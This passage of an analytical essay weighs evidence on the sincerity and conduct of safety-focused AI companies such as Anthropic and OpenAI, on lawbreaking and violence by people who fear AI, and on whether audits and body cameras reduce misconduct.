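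That answer is convenient, but it makes continued building weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose that 95% of executives who only pretend to fear extinction would keep building, and so would 60% of those who sincerely fear it. Someone who started out thinking pretense and sincerity equally likely should then put the chance of pretense at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

or 61%, up from 50%.

What people said before they had anything to sell is better evidence. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, Hubinger published research on how AI systems might come to pursue the wrong goals. Private statements also help, because people at a company that used fear as marketing would sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says the reverse is true. Internal messages could settle this, as they did for Uber, but so far the evidence is mainly his word and the agreement of some colleagues.

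Giving up money is another sign of sincerity. Coxon left Anthropic before his first shares vested, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that collects the claims made about him. He also gained a huge audience, and the *Wall Street Journal* quoted him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, so he had planned the publicity. That doesn't show he was insincere, since anyone with a warning wants people to hear it. He was less careful about his credentials. He wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which was true, but he was at Anthropic for only six weeks to four months, depending on the account.

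Sincere people can also benefit from what they believe. Ball suggests that the industry's leaders have come to believe a flattering story, that only they are brilliant enough to build something so dangerous. A belief like that would pass all these tests and could still be wrong. To find out, one would have to ask Hubinger how he arrived at 10% and what would make him change it.

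## The conduct of AI companies founded on safety

Hubinger works for Anthropic, which builds the technology he fears could kill everyone. Its founders have voiced similar fears. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of them among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it too. Leaders of both companies have said they build AI anyway because others will if they don't, and because it is better for careful people to lead.

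### The argument for racing

Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic similarly argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. It calls this a "calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025.

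The argument has four premises.

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. The companies in the lead will have the most influence over how safely it is built.
3. We are more careful than whoever would lead in our place.
4. Our joining the race doesn't add more danger than our care removes.

There is some evidence for the first three. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, so less careful developers exist, at least by the institute's standards. On influence, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

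But each company judges the third premise for itself, and each new one tends to reach the same conclusion. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Six years later, seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some former employees told Nolan that personal conflicts also played a part. Each founding also added a competitor, which made the first premise more convincing to the next group.

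The fourth premise is the hardest to check. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds powerful AI first and 14% if the careful one does, and the careful one has a one in three chance of being first. By joining the race, it lowers the risk by

1/3 × (20 − 14) = 2 percentage points

If another competitor makes everyone hurry, and the hurry adds more than 2 points, the careful company has made the world more dangerous.

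Once the company has joined the race, the argument for joining can also easily become an excuse for doing whatever keeps the company in front. Suppose the careful company drops some safeguards to move faster. Its chance of being first rises to one in two, but the risk if it wins rises to 17%. A company that looks only at its position will think it has made progress, even though it now lowers the overall risk by only 1.5 percentage points.

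The company could use this reasoning to set aside almost any rule that slows it down, including a law or its own promise. The people doing the calculation choose the numbers and own shares, as with the founder who valued her own refrigerator. People who worry about AI disagree about whether to accept the argument. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible ones are ahead.

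### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose the company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

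Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. Within days the company released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his stake. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. The SEC doesn't seem to have announced any finding.

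Nobody at OpenAI defended the terms as necessary for the mission. The terms protected the company's reputation but harmed its mission, because outsiders can judge whether a company is careful only if people who have worked there are free to talk. If Altman didn't know about the terms, they look more like aggressive lawyering than noble cause corruption. Even if he did know, and his explanation was therefore false, we still wouldn't know why he wanted them.

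Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as one of its founders admitted in July 2024, after the reports about OpenAI. He cited the company's mission as a reason to stop using the clauses, saying that they conflicted with it, and said that people who had signed them were free to speak.

### Pirated books

Anthropic started downloading pirated books within months of its founding in 2021. Over the next year and a half it collected more than seven million copies from online pirate libraries. Three authors sued in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. He ruled the same about Anthropic's later practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But he ruled that fair use didn't cover building a permanent library out of pirated copies, and he ordered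 a trial over those copies.

Anthropic settled before trial in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, without admitting liability. The company's lawyer emphasized the part of the ruling that Anthropic had won and called the remaining claims "legacy" claims. She added that the company was still committed to developing safe AI, but didn't offer this as an excuse for the piracy.

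The best evidence of motive comes from the company's internal records. Alsup quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully, which is a reason of convenience. Amodei doesn't seem to have argued that the slog would have let less careful companies get ahead, though someone who accepts the argument for racing could say so.

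This would not have been a Dirty Harry problem either, because clean means were available. Printed copies of the works in the settlement would have cost about $10 million at $20 each, and Anthropic later did buy printed books on a large scale. The settlement cost roughly 150 times as much, but that was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued the company. A competitor deciding whether to obey copyright law might conclude that piracy had been worth it.

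### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment, that the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards couldn't keep up. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this commitment.

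Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds regular risk reports, with rules for outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to *Time*, the company still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company that believes it is slightly behind would never have to delay development under such a rule.

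Anthropic was open about its reasons. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member compared the old policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

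The comparison may reveal more than the board member intended. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer toward the Sirens. A promise to pause is likewise most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic would reply that pausing alone doesn't help anyone if its competitors carry on. That may be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen it when it made the promise in 2023, because it already had competitors then.

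No law required Anthropic to keep its promise. It is harder to say whether it broke the promise, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The 2024 version said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now think such promises from AI companies are worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

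It seems fairest to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise when keeping it might have started to hurt the company. People who had joined or praised the company because of the promise have good reason to feel let down. But Anthropic withdrew it publicly and explained why, so customers, staff and governments could respond, whereas officials had no such chance with Uber's Greyball program.

Anthropic has also kept at least one restriction that cost it business. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and by September it was hiring salespeople to try to restart military contracts. It is hard to explain why Anthropic would give up that business if its safety mission were purely a pretext. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost but calls other things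 it has done deeply disappointing.

### Tracking activists

In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in the *American Prospect* that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to track activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called the approach "pre-crime" because it tries to predict incidents. A day or so later, Krištopaitytė (2026) covered the story under the headline *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, but its job advertisements and its staff's public remarks allow a partial check of his report.

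Anthropic's job advertisements and statements by the company and its staff confirm part of the story. The advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists "activism" among the global threats to track, between crime and insider risk. Boguslaw quotes similar wording from another advertisement. He also quotes a podcast in which one of Anthropic's security managers said he learned, about an hour ahead, that a protest had been moved forward, and that his team took a visiting executive into a hotel by a service entrance. In July the company told the *Wall Street Journal* that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying conduct and notice early if it escalates.

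None of this shows that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful critics. Staff can route an executive around a protest without knowing who attends, as long as they know when it starts. According to the advertisement for the threat intelligence lead, a different team studies particular people. When Anthropic advertised a job on that team, it described looking for "indicators of escalation toward violence". Boguslaw's most striking example also concerns an apparent threat rather than activism. Anthropic reported a man to the police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later said he was joking, and Anthropic refused to show the police his messages. Anthropic can be criticized for that refusal, but it would have been reckless to ignore what he wrote.

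The word "activism" is still a problem. An analyst whose instructions list it beside terrorism may start to see peaceful protest as an early stage of violence, and a protester has no way to find out whether Anthropic counts her as a person of interest. The company could remove much of the doubt by publishing a rule against tracking lawful protesters. So far there is no evidence that it broke a law or a promise here. Boguslaw sees a conflict with its stand against mass domestic surveillance, but watching for protests near its own executives is very different from helping a government watch a whole population.

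Nobody he quotes cites Anthropic's mission as the reason for the monitoring. It would be more worrying if they did, because a company that thinks humanity's survival depends on it could come to see its critics as a threat to humanity.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published an open letter against the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The letter says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety branding to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and of trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the letter as the work of a "rare coalition". The letter had more than 1,000 signatories by November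 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three charges the Center for AI Safety makes against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken bills on AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned about a company persuading itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". His warning is close to a charge of noble cause corruption, although he doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a law.

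A spokesperson for Anthropic answered in general terms, telling Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that carefully built AI can succeed commercially. This restates the second premise of the argument for racing and doesn't address the three charges. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. They could believe this because they think Anthropic is reckless or because they think it is ahead of its competitors, and only the first is a criticism of its character.

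The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges doesn't fit the February change, which the company announced and discussed in interviews. The word better fits May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed a security standard about a week before releasing a model that had to meet it, though it published that change too. The company also hasn't hidden the danger from investors, since its prospectus warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

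The list of signatories is also weaker evidence than it looks. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside people who want to stop it, so they can't share a view of what makes a company safe. Igor Babuschkin, who also signed, co-founded xAI, one of the companies with a failing grade. The signatories do seem to share a dislike of one company gaining so much power while claiming to be good.

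The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a reasonable complaint about honesty, but it does not show whether Anthropic behaves worse than companies that make no such claim.

### Mission or competition

If companies with no safety mission do the same things, the mission isn't needed to explain them. Court records show that Meta employees also downloaded pirated books to train AI, after one of them wrote that doing so from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". Companies outside AI monitor activists too. In 2020 Amazon advertised for analysts to track "labor organizing threats", and reporters found that its security staff had been watching environmental groups. Anthropic's own security manager said on the podcast that such work makes sense "in any industry".

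| Episode | Law or promise broken | Mission given as the reason | Rivals with no such mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Disputed, no known finding | No | Such clauses are common, but threatening vested equity is unusual |
| Anthropic's pirated books | Probably a law, settled before trial | No | Meta did the same |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Promise withdrawn | Indirectly | Many never made one |
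| Anthropic's monitoring of activists | None known | No | Amazon did something similar |

The promise to pause is the hardest to compare across companies. OpenAI and Google had already said in 2025 that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an industry-wide retreat. But OpenAI was also founded on safety, and a company that never promised to pause has nothing to withdraw. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their AI, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defense contracts. Competition seems to have pushed companies with very different ideals toward the same conduct.

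This supports half of the second prediction made earlier, that companies founded on safety would weaken their promises when keeping them meant falling behind. The other half was that they would cite the mission as their reason. Anthropic mostly cited competition and weak regulation, although the claim that pausing alone wouldn't help anyone is another form of the argument for racing.

The mission's largest effect might be on who builds advanced AI in the first place. Mark Zuckerberg doesn't need an argument for building it, because he doesn't think it's likely to kill people. Someone who does think so would ordinarily refuse to build it. The argument for racing removes that inhibition, and it may have brought hundreds of talented, frightened people into the industry who would otherwise have stayed out. Comparing how companies treat copyright can't detect this effect, because it happens before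 a company exists.

A company's lobbying is one test of whether it means the argument. If it races only because others would, it should welcome rules that slow everyone down, including itself. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked for changes that weakened a California safety bill, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder California law, which mainly makes companies publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic already published one, so supporting the law required little of it.

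In October 2026, the press obtained a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said some of its ideas, such as Amodei's recent proposals for pacing AI development, were too new to have been drafted as legislation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. The pacing proposals are the ones that would slow Anthropic along with its rivals, so a bill containing them would be much better evidence of its motives than the leaked one.

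## Illegal protest and violence by people who fear AI

Anthropic can hand a draft bill to congressional offices, but most people who want AI development to stop have no such access, and a few of them have broken the law instead. Their actions range from sitting in a doorway to allegedly trying to kill an executive. They fall into three categories: open civil disobedience, sabotage (damage to property that isn't intended to hurt anyone), and violence against people.

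### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) lists a monthly protest and a 30-day hunger strike among the group's actions. On February 22, 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

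In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offenses. She received a 14-day sentence. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting the development of AI. However, Guido Reichstadter, another defendant in the blockade case, had already gone to the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

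Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The legal team had also subpoenaed Sam Altman, hoping he would testify about the dangers of AI, but a court quashed the subpoena. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law.

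The necessity defense resembles Klockars's conditions for a Dirty Harry problem. In California, a defendant must show that there was an emergency and no adequate lawful alternative. Even someone who accepts that superintelligence is an emergency can doubt the second point. Kaufmyn said she wanted to "sound the alarm", and she could have done that lawfully from the sidewalk, although an arrest attracts far more attention.

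Her conduct still differs from most of the wrongdoing described so far, because she hid nothing, she gained nothing, and the court was free to punish her. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) defends this kind of disruption and quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who complained that she went to jail while AI executives who say their products may cause extinction did not. But building AI is legal, and legislators rather than a San Francisco jury should decide whether it should be.

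Fear of AI may also be only part of why someone takes part in a blockade. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Reichstadter spent two weeks on hunger strike over climate change in 2022, then 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He seems to take drastic action for causes he believes in, and AI became one of them.

Many other people arrested in protests over AI have different grievances. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Americans risking arrest to oppose data centers in their own communities. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour occupation. Attributing all of these protests to fear of extinction would greatly exaggerate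 how much lawbreaking that fear has caused.

### A founder's break with nonviolence

Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was due to stand trial with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter over the blockades. A press release for a November 21, 2025 event at the courthouse quoted him as saying the defendants had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI. Techdirt reported that he compared letting the company continue to allowing the murder of everyone he loved.

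Before dawn that day, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. OpenAI later locked down its San Francisco offices, and a message to staff warned that an activist from the group had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. A court issued a warrant for his arrest, and he was still missing in April 2026, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

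Kirchner's own words show that he feared a catastrophe. The claim that he meant to hurt people at OpenAI rests instead on a warning whose source OpenAI did not name and on what his former colleagues said. He is not known to have attacked the company or its staff.

If the reports are right, the belief could have contributed to Kirchner's leaving, because someone who thinks a company is about to murder everyone he loves will find it hard to be satisfied with sitting in its doorway. But the belief alone can't explain why he left, since Kaufmyn and Reichstadter made the same case against OpenAI and went to court.

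### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious case so far is an attack on April 10, 2026. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. He faces federal charges as well as state charges that include attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

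Police say they found a document on him that called for killing AI executives and their investors. In it he admitted trying to kill Altman, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that he had written about "our impending extinction". According to The Spectator, he also wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

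If the document is genuine, it is unusually good evidence of his motive, because he wrote at least some of it before his arrest. He also had nothing obvious to gain and took the risk himself, so his stated motive is unlikely to be a pretext.

But his lawyers say he was in acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. At a July hearing, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution, though the defense was not pursuing it at that point (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). His public defender called the case a "property crime, at best", according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*. That would make it sabotage, but this is hard to reconcile with a document that includes an admission that he tried to kill someone.

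He could have been both mentally ill and motivated by his beliefs. The FBI says the attack was planned, but people with psychosis can make plans. Illness may have made him more willing to act, and his fear of AI may have determined whom he attacked. We can't tell whether he would have attacked someone else, or nobody, if he had never read about extinction. In the document, he also told Altman that surviving would be "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself, an idea that has little to do with AI safety.

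It isn't certain that he acted alone. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Two nights after the attack, police arrested two more people over a shooting near Altman's house. OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with him. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) called the target unclear, so the shooting shouldn't count as an attack over AI without better evidence.

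### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group around Jack LaSota, who blogged under the name Ziz. Several of them met through the Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry about AI, but they fell out with its main organizations. In 2019 LaSota and three others blocked the way into a rationalist retreat and accused its organizers of misconduct. Six people have died in events connected with the group.

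| Date | Who died | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate | Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her while tenants were attacking him |
| December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko, parents of an associate | Someone shot them at their home in Pennsylvania |
| January 2025 | Curtis Lind | An attacker stabbed him before he could testify about 2022 |
| January 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate | They died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont |

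None of the dead outside the group's own circle worked on AI, and nobody appears to have chosen a victim in order to slow AI down. The dispute with Lind began over unpaid rent, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying. The shootout began when agents stopped a car.

Beliefs about AI help explain how these people met, and may have contributed to a habit of following strange arguments to extreme conclusions. LaSota concluded from ideas in decision theory, which some AI safety researchers study, that one should never give in to a threat. A person who applies that rule to landlords and border agents is dangerous, but the rule has nothing to do with whether AI will kill everyone. The group also held militant vegan views.

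HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* cites the Zizians as a reason for growing concern about anti-technology extremism. "Anti-technology" seems a poor description of the group, since it included programmers and its victims had no role in building technology.

### What "anti-tech extremism" covers

Researchers on terrorism mostly discuss violence over AI as a form of anti-technology extremism. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes an ideology whose ultimate goal is to eradicate technology, and in which AI is a powerful symbol of the whole system. Stop AI doesn't fit this description, because it wants to ban only one technology. Most people who fear superintelligence don't fit it either, and many of them are enthusiastic about other technologies, from vaccines to nuclear power. Moreno-Gama is harder to classify, because he called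 himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute, separates three complaints about technology: that it takes people's livelihoods, that it cuts them off from nature and each other, and that it threatens humanity's existence. It links a particularly violent strain of extremism to the third. This supports the worry that fear of catastrophe is more dangerous than fear of losing a job. But a study of people who turned violent can't show how many others hold the same idea and harm nobody.

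The label can also do damage. MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label*, which draws on documents obtained by *Wired*, reports that American security agencies have produced more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports on hostility to AI. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) objects that the term lumps together worries about water, jobs and surveillance. An agency analyst could make the same mistake as an Anthropic analyst whose list of threats includes "activism". The Lowy Institute is more careful, and says that Pause AI and Stop AI reflect genuine public concern and don't necessarily lead to radicalization.

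### Millions of worried people

Surveys of whether people fear AI can't show how many would support an attack. The survey of apocalyptic beliefs described earlier covered government measures such as martial law. Researchers who study party politics have asked about violence directly, for example whether it is justified for one's own party to use violence to advance its political goals. One respondent may picture a shoving match and another a murder. After Westwood and colleagues fixed this and other problems, their median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier work.

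A good survey about AI would therefore name an act, such as setting fire to an executive's house, and ask whether it was justified. It would also ask people who don't fear AI the same question, since a few respondents will approve of almost anything.

Even an accurate answer would say little about who will attack. Suppose that only one American adult in 100 seriously expects AI to kill everyone. That is about 2.6 million people. If 2.9% of them approved of violence, there would be

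2,600,000 × 0.029 ≈ 75,000

supporters of violence. Moreno-Gama seems to be the only person accused of attacking an AI executive in 2025 or 2026 whose own writing gives extinction as the reason. For comparison, the general American homicide rate of about 5 per 100,000 would produce roughly 130 killings a year in a group of 2.6 million.

A neighbor's fear of AI is not a reason to think they are dangerous. AI executives face a greater risk because millions of people are worried about AI and only a few potential targets are famous. Even one attacker among several million people makes it sensible for those executives to pay for guards.

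*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) finds a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. This may be because most people who expect a catastrophe also think that crime won't prevent it, though some critics would take the gap as a sign that advocates don't mean what they say.

### Environmental and animal rights campaigns

Two older movements suggest what to expect if fear of AI continues to spread. In 2002 an FBI official told Congress that the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front had committed more than 600 crimes in the United States since 1996, causing over $43 million in damage. Neither is known to have killed anyone there. Millions of people supported the same broad causes, and the large environmental organizations didn't take part in the crimes.

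People who fear AI have so far produced nothing like that campaign of sabotage. The National (2025) reported a warning from the researcher Mauro Lubrano that data centers could become targets, and that accelerating change could make anti-technology extremism last longer than other kinds. He may be right, but sabotage appeals less to someone who fears human extinction, because damaging one data center saves no one if the others keep running, whereas an activist who takes four chickens from a poultry plant has saved those four.

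The same reasoning could push a desperate person toward something worse. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, worked alone and killed three people between 1978 and 1995. He objected mainly to what industrial society did to human freedom. In 2011, a group in Mexico injured two professors with a parcel bomb and cited, among other things, the danger of self-replicating nanotechnology, a concern closer to today's fears about AI. These cases suggest that the greatest danger comes from individuals and tiny groups, who don't need a movement's approval.

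Courts have treated nonviolent lawbreakers from the older movements at least as harshly as Kaufmyn. Zoe Rosenberg, who took the four chickens, received 90 days in jail, according to Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025). The Intercept (2023) reported that in an earlier case, a judge barred the animal rights activist Wayne Hsiung from arguing necessity. British courts have gone further. Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* describes how Roger Hallam was imprisoned over a climate protest he did not take part in. Long sentences may deter some protesters, but if an open sit-in can lead to years in prison, secrecy starts to look more attractive.

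### How campaigners have responded

Stop AI publicly distanced itself from Kirchner when he disappeared, which counts against the worry that a group that depends on public trust would hide a member's misconduct. After the attack on Altman's home, the group said that Kirchner and Reichstadter had been out of it since 2025 and that its current leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence".

Stop AI's statement on Kirchner's disappearance included the line "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* thought this was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. In the same discussion, what appears to be a statement from PauseAI US says the group's mission is "to deliver a moral message, never a threat" and discloses that it organized a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before he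 founded Stop AI.

So far this fits the prediction that violence would stay very rare and that established groups wouldn't organize it. But the prediction nearly failed, because the man who reportedly wanted to give up nonviolence had helped to found one of those groups. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says his client had also publicly advocated peaceful measures, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). A group could also easily pass the "members in good standing" test proposed earlier by expelling an attacker afterward.

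Yudkowsky has argued at length that unlawful violence wouldn't work. Critics often bring up his 2023 essay in *Time*, in which he said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not inviting readers to attack anyone. Still, a frightened reader could conclude from the essay that the danger justifies bombs and that governments are failing to act.

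Experts disagree about whose words do the most harm. Abrams, in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, wants a public discussion based on facts rather than fear. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive, mostly from people selling AI, can also make people desperate. In AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*, Lubrano blames weak regulation, saying that when authorities don't act, "people affected are going to take action".

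Abrams's advice works well against exaggeration, but it is much harder to apply to someone like Hubinger, who sincerely puts the chance of extinction above 10% and would have to hide his view to sound less apocalyptic. He can still tell frightened listeners what lawful action might help, so that they have an alternative to despair.

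## Which institutional checks reduce misconduct

A lawful alternative helps frightened people only if they take it. Institutions can also inspect people's work, record it, or punish rule-breakers. Most evaluations of these checks measured ordinary misconduct, and a person who thinks she is right may respond differently. Klockars wanted to punish officers who use dirty means, but someone who thinks a rule is wrong may risk the penalty and ignore a code of ethics. A colleague who refuses to help, or a record she can't alter, could still stop her.

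### Outside audits

Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who therefore had a reason to report low readings. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, picked at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, and a second team rechecked some of the readings.

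Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the rechecks showed that 59% did. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded a limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

Benjamin Olken ran a similar trial in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Normally a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told some villages that an audit was certain, then had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the roads had cost. The share of spending that went missing was 8 percentage points lower in the villages that had been told to expect an audit.

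The people in these trials were mostly protecting their own money. But an audit's result doesn't depend on the motives of the person being audited, so a factory manager who sincerely thought the pollution limits were foolish would have got the same reading. The auditor's motives matter much more. Duflo and her colleagues stopped auditors from depending on factories for money, but didn't test what happens when auditors share a cause with the people they audit.

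### Body cameras

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first randomized trial of police body cameras, in Rialto, California. For a year, the researchers randomly chose on which of 988 shifts officers would wear cameras. Officers were about twice as likely to use force on shifts without cameras.

That result rests on 25 incidents, 17 without cameras and 8 with them, according to the website Crime in America. If cameras made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions calls the difference statistically significant, so whether it is significant depends on the test used. One of the researchers, William Farrar, was also Rialto's police chief.

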